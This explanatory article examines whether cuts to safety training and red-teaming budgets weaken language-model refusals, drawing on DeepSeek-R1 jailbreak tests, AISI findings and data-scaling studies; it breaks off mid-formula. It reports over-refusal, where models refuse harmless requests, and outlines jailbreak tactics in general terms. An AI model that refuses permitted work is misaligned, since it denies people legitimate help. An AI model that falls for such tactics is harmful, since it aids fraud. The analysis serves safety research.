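# Do smaller budgets for safety training and red-teaming weaken refusals in language models?

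## How refusals are trained, tested and paid for

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline requests for harmful help, such as the text for a scam or instructions for making a weapon. A model that has only learned to predict text does not reliably decline these requests. Developers add this behaviour afterwards through example answers and further training, then attack the model to find where it fails. Both steps take money and time, and a developer short of either could do less of both. The resulting model would presumably give harmful answers more readily, but it is harder to establish how much more readily and which cuts are responsible.

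In early 2025, Cisco, the networking company, and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with a reported training cost of about $6 million, and obtained a harmful answer to every request they tried. Fortune (2025) reported the result within days. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". According to TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking*, DJ Sampath, a vice-president at Cisco, told WIRED that the model might have been cheaper to build, but the investment had perhaps not gone into safety. These are separate accusations, because cheap methods could damage refusals even if a developer had spent enough on them, and a developer using expensive methods could still neglect refusals. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how models learn to refuse.

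### From a request to a refusal

Suppose someone asks a model for a text message that impersonates a bank and persuades the reader to give up a password.

A base model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of it, but has not been trained as an assistant. It treats the request as the beginning of a document, and might continue with more requests of the same kind, a forum moderator's complaint, or a passable fake message, depending on what tends to follow such words in its training text. It may also produce a refusal, since that text includes refusals, but nothing makes that the usual result.

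Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and it usually begins with worked examples. Most have nothing to do with safety, such as a cooking question with a good answer, or a piece of faulty code with its correction. Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model which requests to refuse and how to answer them safely. It adds examples with harmful requests. For instance, an annotator writes a request for a phishing email and then the answer a good assistant should give, which might decline, explain why, and offer to describe how people can recognise phishing. Training makes each word of that answer more probable, given the request and the words before it. Developers don't write an example for every possible fraud, so they rely on the model to generalise from the frauds in its training examples to others. Much of the argument over budgets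 is about how many examples that takes.

Next comes preference training, which uses pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as better. Comparing two answers is quicker than writing one, and it can teach finer distinctions, for instance between a curt refusal and a helpful one. In the fuller version of the method, developers first use the pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. They fit the scores so that the probability of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B is

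1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the refusal scores 2 and the fake bank message scores 0, the formula gives the refusal an 88% chance of being the preferred answer. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. It typically learns to increase the score minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far its answers have drifted from those of the model it started as. The penalty stops it from producing strange text that happens to score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a cheap form of preference training that adjusts the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

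When a user asks for a fake message, an annotator who judged only helpfulness would have to prefer the most convincing one. Some developers therefore score helpfulness and safety separately and use a rule to decide which score counts for a given request.

By now the model probably refuses the phishing request as first written. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make it misbehave anyway, so that the developer can fix the faults they find. They reword the request or put it in a misleading context until something works. A prompt that makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse is called a jailbreak. The developer pairs the successful prompts with safe answers, adds them to the training data, trains the model again, and has the testers try both the old attacks and new ones. Red-teaming alone doesn't change the model. If a team finds fifty jailbreaks in the week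 before release and there is no time to retrain, the faults remain, though the developer can still use the findings, for instance to decide whether to release the model at all.

All of these stages change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they produce model-level safeguards. A provider can also run system-level safeguards around the model. One classifier might check the request for the bank message before it reaches the model, and another might check the answer before it reaches the user. These filters can block the phishing message even if the model would have written it. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1. They get the trained refusals but not the developer's filters, though they can add their own, as Cisco recommended that businesses do.

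### What "weaker refusal" can mean

A model's refusals can get worse in more than one way, and a budget cut that causes one problem doesn't necessarily cause the others.

In the simplest failure, the model answers the request for the fake bank message even though the user has tried no tricks. In another, it refuses the plain request but complies when the user tries a jailbreak. Most people who type a harmful request into a chatbot are probably not skilled attackers, so the first kind of failure matters most for them, while the second matters for determined criminals. A model can refuse 99 of 100 plain requests and still answer most of them when jailbroken.

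Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. A customer who asks how to tell whether a message from the bank is genuine uses many of the same words as a fraudster trying to fake one. A smaller budget can reduce or increase over-refusal. With fewer safety examples, a model may refuse fewer requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and the developer may count this as an improvement. Or the developer may cut the careful borderline examples and keep the crude ones, in which case the model will refuse both the customer and the fraudster. A test that doesn't measure over-refusal can't distinguish good judgement from reluctance to answer, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

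The usual measure for jailbreaks is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtained a harmful answer. Suppose a program makes ten attempts at each of 20 harmful requests, and for 9 of the requests at least one attempt gets a harmful answer. The attack success rate is 9/20, or 45%, even if only 12 of the 200 attempts (6%) worked. Cisco used the measure in this form, as the percentage of harmful behaviours for which its program found a jailbreak.

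The number therefore depends on the attacker's persistence as well as on the model. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 40% of the time, and at least one of a hundred will succeed more than 99% of the time. If a cut in safety training doubles the chance per attempt to 10%, the success rate rises from 40% to 65% with ten attempts, but only from just over 99% to almost exactly 100% with a hundred. An attack that nearly always works is thus a poor way to compare a well-funded model with a badly funded one. The rate also depends on the judge, the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. If a stricter judge rejects two of the nine answers as too vague to help anyone, the rate falls from 45% to 35%.

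### What a safety budget pays for

A safety budget covers at least six things with different prices, and a developer can cut one without cutting the others.

The number of safety examples is the easiest part of the budget to count and to vary in experiments, but it does not measure how much time annotators spent. A set of 5,000 examples takes 1,000 hours of work at twelve minutes each and 250 hours at three minutes each. Whether the faster set is as good depends on how annotators would have used the other nine minutes. Developers can also have an existing model write or grade the examples, which replaces most of the hours with computing time.

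Training on the safety examples usually takes little computing time compared with training the base model, because a few thousand answers are very little text. Reinforcement learning takes more, because the model has to keep writing new answers throughout training and a reward model has to score them.

Red-teaming takes testers' hours, and here too computing time can replace some of people's work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example. The company, which makes the Claude models, pays outsiders for jailbreaks through a bounty programme with hundreds of participants. In February 2026 it set a goal of developing an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants together. In October it announced that an automated system had met the goal, based on a comparison on its biological-weapons classifiers. Those classifiers are system-level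 safeguards, so the result doesn't show that a program can replace people in testing trained refusals, but it does mean that a fall in testers' hours is weak evidence of less testing. Simple automated tests can be very cheap. Cisco put the total cost of its DeepSeek assessment at under $50.

Calendar time before release is harder to buy than extra testers. Testing and repair alternate, so each new round of testing needs the model as repaired after the previous round. A developer with four weeks can run four weekly rounds, while a developer with one week can run only one, even with four times as many testers, though the extra testers will find more faults.

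Finally, a provider pays for filters each time they run. It pays for training once per model, but a classifier that reads every request and answer costs more as the number of users grows. The provider could cut spending on filters long after release without changing the refusals trained into the model's weights.

A low total training cost is therefore weak evidence of how much a developer spent on safety training and testing. For example, a developer might spend $100 million on a model, including $2 million on safety data and testing. If a better design then cuts the rest of the bill from $98 million to $8 million, the new model costs a tenth as much with the same spending on safety, whose share rises from 2% to 20%. Testing can also shrink while the total hardly changes, as when a rich developer brings a release forward by a month and the red team loses half its time. The $6 million that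 Cisco repeated for DeepSeek-R1 is a total training cost. Cisco blamed reinforcement learning, having the model check its own written reasoning, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). A developer with a large safety budget could use any of these training methods.

### What developers disclose

Public information is mostly insufficient to compare what each developer spent on each part of its safety budget with how its models behave. That comparison would be the direct way to answer the question.

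Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that laboratories report, among other things, how they divide their computing power. In one of the few published figures, the company estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

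That figure is more than most companies disclose, but it is of little help with refusals because it covers about a week at one company and safety work in general, of which refusal training is at most a part. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't directly measure the company's total effort. An annotator who spends twelve minutes on a good example, for instance, uses almost no computing power.

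It is also hard to classify spending as safety or capability work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define which uses of computing power make AI systems more capable, so that laws or voluntary agreements could limit them. They concluded that the boundaries are too fuzzy to sort every use perfectly, and settled for a rule that errs towards counting work as capability work. Their rule also treats activities that need little computing power as negligible. That is sensible for their purpose, but anyone who used the rule to measure spending on refusals would leave out much of the human work that refusals depend on. Preference training is even harder to classify, because the same run can teach a model to be more useful and to refuse phishing requests, and any division of its cost between the two is partly a matter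 of convention.

Developers are somewhat better at disclosing test results than spending, but their disclosure is still patchy. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports on a survey of 30 AI agents, including chat, browser and workflow products. The developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no data from third-party testing. The survey covered finished products, and a developer may well publish results for the underlying model. Disclosure also varies widely among large developers. In July 2026, reviewers for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave nine companies grades for information sharing that ranged from B+ to D-.

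Such grades do not directly measure effort, though they are easy to misread that way. The index relies largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, with a survey to fill the gaps. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that only five of the nine companies completed the survey, with no response from Alibaba, xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing can therefore look much like one that hardly tests. Commentators who attribute a model's weak refusals to a small safety budget usually have measurements of the refusals but are guessing at the budget.

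## Three views of what budget cuts do to refusals

Explanations of weak refusals mostly follow one of three views. On the effort view, good refusals take long and expensive work, so cuts weaken them. On the cheap-refusal view, a few hundred to a few thousand good examples produce most of the behaviour, so a failure to refuse reflects the developer's priorities and is weak evidence of what it could afford. On the wrong-variable view, the size of the budget explains little, because the kind of training, the developer's content policy and the filters around the model matter more. Few researchers hold any of these views in a pure form, and several have supplied evidence for two.

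### The effort view

People who hold the effort view think the work of finding and repairing gaps in a model's refusals never runs out, so a developer who does less of it releases a model with more gaps. A fraudster who wants a fake bank message can ask for it plainly, in another language, or as a small part of a longer, more innocent task, and fraud is only one of many subjects. A developer's safety examples cover some combinations of subject and phrasing, and the model has to generalise to the rest. Where it fails to, it leaves a gap that somebody must find and repair.

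The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states this view most directly. The institute, a government body that attacks leading models in partnership with their developers, concluded that robust defences seem to come mainly from "the effort and resource invested" in them. It reached this conclusion partly because a model's capability had little to do with its resistance in a public attack competition. Some people had expected smarter models to understand an attack well enough to resist it, as Davies (2025) recalled in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work. The large improvements came where companies had worked on the problem directly, with extra safety training, classifiers that monitor conversations, and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

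The institute's testers also attacked the same model on different subjects, and needed far longer to break it on biological misuse, where companies have concentrated their defences, than on other harms. Targeted effort can explain this difference, but the model's total training cost can't, because it is the same in both cases. The institute adds that subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to defend.

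Attackers also improve. Davies said that whenever defenders had made progress, his team had come up with more sophisticated attacks. If so, a model becomes easier to attack after its developer stops paying for red-teaming, even though the model itself hasn't changed. "If you're not continuously red-teaming your AI, you're already compromised," Alex Polyakov, who runs the security company Adversa AI, said of DeepSeek-R1, as quoted in Tangermann's *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*.

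The Cisco and University of Pennsylvania researchers applied the same reasoning to a whole company. DeepSeek had reportedly trained R1 on a fraction of its rivals' budgets, and Cisco wrote that this "comes at a different cost: safety and security". The researchers also noted that DeepSeek got its results without relying on expensive human-labelled data. Careful safety examples have traditionally been labelled by humans, so DeepSeek may have saved money on them, but the post doesn't establish that it did.

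Testers make a similar complaint about time. In July 2026, some told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. A 2025 Financial Times report, summarized in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, had already described shortened testing at OpenAI. Windows Central quotes one of the people involved: "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Much of this testing measures what a model can do, such as whether it could help with a biological weapon, so only part of the complaint concerns refusals.

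### The cheap-refusal view

A base model's training data already includes a lot of text about fraud and poison, and about people declining to help with them. Training the model to act on what it already recognises might therefore take very little data, whereas teaching a model from nothing to recognise a phishing request would presumably take much more.

*R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. When asked outright whether requests were harmful, the models could tell about as well as ordinary assistants, yet they usually helped when they received harmful requests in the normal way. Telling a model to judge the request before answering substantially reduced the number of harmful answers, without any training. The paper concluded that such models "already possess sufficient safety knowledge" but fail to use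 it. Its remedy was a small set of examples in which the chain of thought includes a short judgement of harm before attempting a solution. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) went further, reporting that "a mere 10 samples" were enough to switch refusals on.

The idea that safety training can work on a small budget is older than reasoning models. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that adding a few hundred safety examples to ordinary training data made an early Meta model much safer, but that adding too many made it refuse harmless questions. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that the choice of examples matters more than their number, since a small, well-chosen subset worked about as well as the full collection. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in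 *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, used DPO to make models harder to jailbreak for a few dollars of computing time, and called such improvements "affordable and accessible".

One view is that a company that spent millions on a model must have had some reason other than money for leaving out a repair that costs a few dollars. One reader made this objection under Cisco's post, suggesting that DeepSeek had put little or no emphasis on safety and that its training methods hadn't damaged anything. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, blames the Chinese Communist Party's "desire for speed and influence". Both explanations imply that the developer could have had safeguards but preferred something else, though no test of a model can confirm the CSIS claim about motives.

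Refusals probably cost more than these prices suggest, because the low-cost studies borrow much of their material. Bianchi and colleagues took their harmful questions from a red-teaming collection that Anthropic had already made, and used an OpenAI model to write the safe answers. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues drew on nine public datasets and started from models whose developers had already given them preference training. Selecting a few hundred excellent examples from tens of thousands also depends on someone having produced the larger set. I think the view that refusals are cheap still holds in a narrower form. The material is now public, so a developer with little money can use it as easily as an academic can, but the low cost of borrowing it doesn't show what the next improvement would cost a developer who has already used it all.

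A second doubt is how much protection these examples provide. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* describes its method as "not completely foolproof". *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-training methods designed for reasoning models. Both worked perfectly when the harmful request appeared in one place, but less reliably when the model had to infer the harmful aim from scattered fragments. Both also made the model refuse harmless requests far more often.

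Safety training can also reduce a model's reasoning ability, a loss researchers call the safety tax. Xie and colleagues set out to reduce this loss. In their experiments, ordinary safety fine-tuning made a model much safer but much worse at mathematics. Having the model rephrase the safety examples in its own words before training avoided a good part of the loss. A developer might therefore do less refusal training to protect its benchmark scores, even if the training cost nothing.

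### The wrong-variable view

Much of the support for this view comes from DeepSeek's own safety report, which accompanies *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The company built R1 and an ordinary assistant, DeepSeek-V3, on the same base model, and reused some of V3's training data for R1. Yet without filters, jailbreaks succeeded far more often on R1 than on V3. The two models share a developer and the most expensive stage of their training, so the total budget is a poor explanation for the gap. The obvious difference is that R1 had extensive training in reasoning. A possible mechanism, suggested by In and colleagues, is that such training rewards solving the task so strongly that the model's knowledge of harm stays unused. This explanation is not conclusive, because DeepSeek may also have spent less on safety examples for R1 than for V3.

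The same report shows that resistance to jailbreaks depends heavily on filters. DeepSeek's service checks each conversation against a list of keywords and sends any matches to V3, which decides whether to withdraw the answer. With this filter on, both models resisted jailbreaks well. DeepSeek says that reasoning models depend on such checks more than other models, and that open-weight models are easier to jailbreak when run locally without them. On this account, someone who tests a downloaded copy of R1 and someone who uses DeepSeek's own service can reach opposite conclusions about the same weights, regardless of how much the company spent on them.

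Refusal scores depend partly on content policy, because every refusal test is built on a judgment about what a model should refuse. DeepSeek attributed R1's poor score on HarmBench, the public collection of harmful requests that Cisco also drew its prompts from, to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for the lyrics of a well-known song. A developer that doesn't regard song lyrics as dangerous has no reason to train its model to withhold them. DeepSeek also says it prefers a safe answer with a warning to a flat refusal, and in one of its own tests it gave full marks to the warning and slightly fewer to the refusal. This policy is reasonable, but it will make a model look weak to anyone who counts refusals. However, DeepSeek benefits from this explanation, and song lyrics don't account for the jailbreak results in the same report.

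People with no such interest have made two further observations. Tangermann noted that Llama 3.1, made by Meta, a very rich company, did almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test. And when Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues gave Llama and Qwen models the same kind of safety training, the Llama models improved much faster. Both developers had used similar amounts of pre-training data and had already applied DPO, and the researchers couldn't find a difference that would explain the result.

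### Where the views are compatible

Much of the disagreement arises because the three views address different questions. The effort view is mainly about what happens when one developer does less, the cheap-refusal view about what an acceptable minimum costs, and the wrong-variable view about why one company's model differs from another's. A developer could train a model to refuse plain requests decently for very little money, need years of work to make those refusals hold up against skilled attackers, and still look worse than a less careful rival because the rival runs filters.

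The UK AI Security Institute accepts part of each view. It lists effort and resources as factors, along with companies' decisions about which systems get their best defences, the category of the request, and whether attackers can access the weights. Because the institute counts filters as part of effort, its finding that investment improves safeguards doesn't show that investment improves trained refusals by the same amount. People who hold the wrong-variable view say that filters matter more than budgets, but providers have to pay for filters too, so the disagreement is partly about labels.

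The number of harmful requests is also easily confused with the number of ways to express them. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues wrote that the number of fundamentally distinct harmful requests is limited, but they combined each request in their collection with about twenty styles of attack. Their claim is compatible with the effort view, because even a small set of harmful aims can be expressed in a practically endless number of ways. The important question is whether a model that has learned those aims can recognise them in an unfamiliar form.

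Pelrine's *Security Stress Test* describes a case that both the effort and cheap-refusal camps can cite. A public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Missing effort leaves this kind of gap. But because the jailbreak was already public, DeepSeek could have begun a repair without paying for the search.

### Four questions that divide them

Suppose a developer cuts its safety examples from 10,000 to 1,000. On the cheap-refusal view, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer reached its floor, say 5%, well before the thousandth example, so the cut has no effect. On the effort view, the share keeps falling slowly as the number of examples *n* grows. If it halves with every tenfold increase in *n*, it is roughly proportional to *n*^−0.3, and might be 20% at 100 examples, 10% at 1,000 and 5% at 10,000, so the cut would double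 it. People who hold the wrong-variable view expect the model to matter more than *n*, so the same 1,000 examples might leave one model at 5% and another at 30%. These figures are invented, but researchers can measure the real curves by varying *n* and holding everything else constant. They need to measure plain requests and jailbreaks separately, because someone who holds the effort view can accept that the curve for plain requests flattens early.

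The three views differ on the value of further red-teaming. Suppose testers find forty jailbreaks in the first week and ten in the fourth. The cheap-refusal view predicts, roughly, that the last ten are rewordings of the first forty, so one round of repair may fix them all and the developer loses little by stopping early. On the effort view, the late finds include new kinds of attack, which earlier repairs don't cover and which an outsider will eventually discover. On the wrong-variable view, it matters more whether the developer uses the findings to build a filter or to retrain the model, since a good filter may block attacks that nobody has found yet, whereas retraining may only fix the ones in the data. Simply counting successful attacks won't settle the question, because the institute has found a jailbreak for every system it has tested. The benefit of more testing has to be measured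 by how long an attacker needs, which Davies himself calls a pretty rough measure.

The wrong-variable view is right only if later training greatly weakens refusals, because it holds that a developer can pay for good safety training and then lose the benefit by teaching the model to reason. On the cheap-refusal view, refusals that fade are only dormant, and a small set of safety examples at the end of training should bring them back. People who hold the effort view would expect those examples to restore refusals of plain requests but not of harder ones. They would also treat the fading as a recurring cost, because every new stage of training would require another round of safety examples and testing, which a developer in a hurry is likely to skip.

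On the effort view, comparisons between developers isolate the effect of spending at least roughly. The institute's judgement deserves some weight because it has worked with the companies whose defences it describes. But its competition data show only that capability explains resistance poorly, not that spending explains it well, and it gives no spending figures to compare with its attack times. On the cheap-refusal view, a comparison mostly ranks developers by how much they wanted their models to refuse, so a rich company that cares little about refusals should do as badly as a poor one that cares equally little. On the wrong-variable view, much of the gap between developers should disappear once testers switch off the filters, agree on what counts as harmful, and compare models that had the same kind of training. If a large gap remained and it tracked what each developer had spent on safety,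 that would be strong evidence against this view.

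## How much safety training data a model needs

Several research teams have varied the number of safety examples while keeping the model fixed. In most of these experiments, a few hundred examples brought the rate of harmful answers to plain requests close to its lowest level. Results vary more for jailbreaks, where the benefit of more data depends heavily on the model and the examples. Adding safety examples also often makes models refuse more harmless requests.

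### The first measurements

Bianchi and colleagues added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions. They trained a copy of LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model with 7 billion weights, on each mixture. A larger LLaMA and Falcon, another open-weight model, gave similar results.

Without any safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. For the main comparison, a second model scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 4. The average score began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. The researchers' headline figure of 3% corresponds to about 600 examples. General ability hardly changed. On one reading test, the model scored 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

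The drawback was exaggerated caution, which the model with 2,000 safety examples showed on more than half of 50 harmless questions with alarming words in them, such as how to kill weeds. The researchers suspected that their training set had too few harmless questions of this type. They didn't test jailbreaks because they considered direct requests more common, and they expected expert attackers to get past the safety training. An average harmfulness score is also a poor measure of rare failures, because a model that gives 95 harmless answers and five dangerous ones still has a low average.

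While developing Llama 2-Chat the same year, Meta ran a much larger experiment that looked at rare failures. It trained six versions of the model with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of its roughly 100,000 safety examples, and kept about 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour fixed. Meta's own reward models then scored the answers. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose, average helpfulness stayed level, and very low safety scores gradually disappeared. This is the best early evidence for the effort view, since it suggests that the later tens of thousands of safety examples still removed some bad answers after the average had improved.

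Needless refusals of ordinary prompts remained very rare even with all the safety data, rising from one case to eight, or 0.05%. On 210 borderline prompts, which Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous but weren't, the rate of needless refusals rose from 15% to 27%. One prompt asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. The version trained on half the safety data complained at length about pineapple, while the version trained on all of it replied that such opinions were inappropriate in a professional setting.

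Meta counted needless refusals with a separate classifier, but it scored safety and helpfulness with reward models trained on its own annotators' judgements. The assistant had learned from the same kind of judgements, so some of the improvement in safety could come from the assistant getting better at scoring well on this particular reward model. Meta reported scores for the six versions, not attack success rates, so the experiment can't show how many jailbreaks the extra data stopped.

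### A few hundred examples for plain requests

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) used much less data of both kinds. They trained four base models, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, on 1,024 general examples plus 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' set. They also varied the wording of the refusals.

Increasing the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048 made almost no difference to how often models gave harmful answers to plain requests. With 256 examples, every model answered harmfully at most 6% of the time on each of two tests, whether the refusals in the examples consisted of a stock apology, an explanation or both. With 2,048, the maximum was 4%. Two of the models reached 11% and 12% on one test with intermediate amounts of data, but this was presumably noise, since the rate fell again with more data.

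The same researchers tested the assistants that the developers had released from these base models. Mistral's assistant gave harmful answers to 69% of the plain requests on one test and 78% on the other. With 256 borrowed examples and a short training run, Kim and Kim had brought the same base model down to 8% or less for every wording in their main comparison, so Mistral could very likely have afforded to do the same. This strongly supports the cheap-refusal view, at least for plain requests. Mistral's assistant did answer more harmless requests, which may have been what the company wanted.

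Meta's larger safety effort may have helped its assistant avoid refusing harmless questions. The assistant gave harmful answers to 7% and 4% of plain requests, which is no better than the 256-example versions. But it answered 83% of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, while the 256-example versions of the same base model answered between 40% and 65% in the main comparison. The models differ in much besides safety data, so this improvement can't all be attributed to safety spending.

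Kim and Kim's 256-example models did worse on four harder collections of requests, which include jailbreaks. The Llama versions gave harmful answers to between 20% and 25% of requests on average, and the Mistral versions to between 15% and 27%. Kim and Kim didn't repeat these tests with larger safety sets, so evidence on larger sets has to come from other experiments.

### What larger sets add against jailbreaks

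Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues combined 2,949 harmful requests with about twenty jailbreak styles to make nearly 62,000 prompts. They divided the topics and styles between training and testing. For example, a model might be trained on cybercrime and hate speech, then tested on illegal weapons, fraud and health, with jailbreak styles that weren't in its new training data. The test styles included the ones that had worked best on the original models.

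To build the training data, the researchers ran the prompts through each model and kept those that produced a harmful answer. They paired each harmful answer with a safe one from another model, then used DPO to make the safe answer more likely. Each model had between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs, depending on how often it had produced a harmful answer.

Training on the full sets lowered attack success rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. Three of the four models made most of their gains in the first 2,000 pairs. The smaller Qwen model, with 7 billion weights, kept improving roughly in proportion to the data, so stopping at 2,000 pairs instead of 6,000 would have lost about two-thirds of its improvement. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights became safer than Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion after only 1,000 pairs. The same cut to a safety set could therefore lose little or a lot, depending on how responsive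 the base model is, and a developer could not know which without running the experiment.

The longest training runs took 1.6 hours on a single graphics processor for the small models and 10.2 hours for the large ones, which would cost about $3 and $20 at cloud prices. These figures cover only the final training run and exclude the developers' earlier safety training. Across the whole project, training ran for about 45 hours and safety evaluation for 1,029 hours. The researchers also sorted almost 3,000 requests into 27 topics by hand. To check their automatic judge, five of them labelled 1,000 answers, with three people judging each one.

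That earlier training also weakens the claim that the new refusals generalised to unfamiliar topics, because the developers had probably already covered weapons and fraud. The attack success rate here is an average over single prompts in fixed styles, so a persistent attacker would succeed more often.

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest comparison of small and large safety training sets. The researchers drew 2,400 examples at random from each of three public safety datasets, which contain 19,000, 26,000 and 262,000 examples. They then trained the same two models on each sample and on each full set, with the same method and settings. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on one benchmark that includes both plain requests and jailbreaks, and the average percentage of harmless requests refused on five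 other benchmarks. In each cell, the first number is for the 2,400 examples and the second is for the full set.

| Model | Dataset (full size) | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TRIDENT-Edge (19,000) | 1.8 → 1.5 | 8.1 → 7.3 | 52 → 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TRIDENT-Core (26,000) | 3.3 → 2.2 | 10.0 → 8.3 | 48 → 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WildJailbreak (262,000) | 19.8 → 14.3 | 32.1 → 23.3 | 37 → 29 |
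| Qwen3.5 9B | TRIDENT-Edge (19,000) | 3.9 → 2.5 | 13.4 → 8.8 | 35 → 40 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | TRIDENT-Core (26,000) | 4.3 → 4.2 | 11.6 → 11.8 | 35 → 37 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | WildJailbreak (262,000) | 17.1 → 12.6 | 27.6 → 24.8 | 33 → 28 |

More data usually helped against jailbreaks, but not by much. If the rate of harmful answers is proportional to *n*^−a, where *n* is the number of examples, two measurements are enough to calculate *a*. For Llama and WildJailbreak, *a* is ln(32.1/23.3) / ln(262,000/2,400), or about 0.07, so ten times as many examples reduce harmful answers by about 15%. Across the six rows, the reduction for a tenfold increase ranges from nothing to 37%. Two points can't establish the shape of a curve, and some effects were larger on a second set of jailbreaks. On that set, the full WildJailbreak data cut Llama's rate from 33% to 15%, but Qwen's rose slightly, from 11% to 12%, despite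 a quarter of a million extra examples.

The choice of dataset mattered more than its size. For both models, training on 2,400 random examples from TRIDENT-Edge protected better against jailbreaks than training on all 262,000 from WildJailbreak. Part of that advantage comes from refusing more readily in general, since the models trained on TRIDENT-Edge also refused more harmless requests.

Choosing individual examples carefully helps too. Li and colleagues used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, such as one for financial fraud, and picked short examples that together covered as many safety-related features as possible. After training on 1,200 of these examples, the model gave harmful answers to 10% of jailbreaks in one test, compared with 20% after training on 1,200 random examples from the same dataset. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, however, had found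 that the number of examples mattered more than the variety of topics and attack styles. This may be because their models had already learned to refuse across many topics, whereas Li and colleagues ran this test on a model with no safety training, where a missing topic could leave a real gap.

Small sets of safety examples also make reasoning models safer. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, trained five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 1,000 examples whose chains of thought refer to a written safety policy. The share of safe answers rose by 40 percentage points on average, while reasoning scores fell by about 1%. Training the model with 8 billion weights took 45 minutes on eight graphics processors and raised its share of safe answers on a jailbreak test from 53% to 93%. Meta's ordinary assistant of the same size scored 73% on that test.

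Wang and colleagues selected the 1,000 examples from a much larger pool. They gathered about 530,000 harmful instructions and removed duplicates, which left 41,000. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a chain of thought and an answer for each instruction, and GPT-4o graded the results. Only 2,368 got full marks, and the researchers reduced those to 1,000 while keeping a balance of subjects. They therefore generated about forty answers for each one they used, and a developer who needs a comparable set for a new policy or language may have to repeat most of that work.

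### Why a few examples go so far

On the view that refusal takes little data to teach, a few examples are enough because the base model already recognises harmful requests and only has to learn which response to select. Li and colleagues explain their results this way. If this explanation is right, the model should show some sign of recognising harmful requests before any safety training.

Bianchi and colleagues asked a model trained without safety examples for its opinion of various hateful claims, and it usually gave safe answers, often disagreeing with the claim. But when they told it to write a text defending the same claims, it complied. While building Llama 2, Meta noticed that models needed fewer safety examples when their pretraining data had been filtered less aggressively, possibly because models trained on more objectionable text are better at recognising it.

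Kim and Kim provided more direct evidence by testing base models without fine-tuning them. They gave the models a prompt with five worked examples, including two they had added to demonstrate a safe response to a harmful request. With this prompt, the Llama and Mistral models gave harmful answers to no more than 6% of plain requests, about the same as after fine-tuning on 256 examples. Two demonstrations can't teach a model what fraud, poisoning and burglary have in common, so the models must have learned that already, and the demonstrations only showed them how to respond.

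Refusals also spread well beyond the subjects in the training set. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. The model's rate of unsafe answers on a broader range of harmful requests fell from 26% to 0.1%, but it also refused 74% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, up from 2%. It had apparently become more likely to refuse anything that looked at all suspicious.

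A simple model shows why those two changes tend to come together. Suppose that the chance of a refusal is

1 / (1 + e^−(h + b)),

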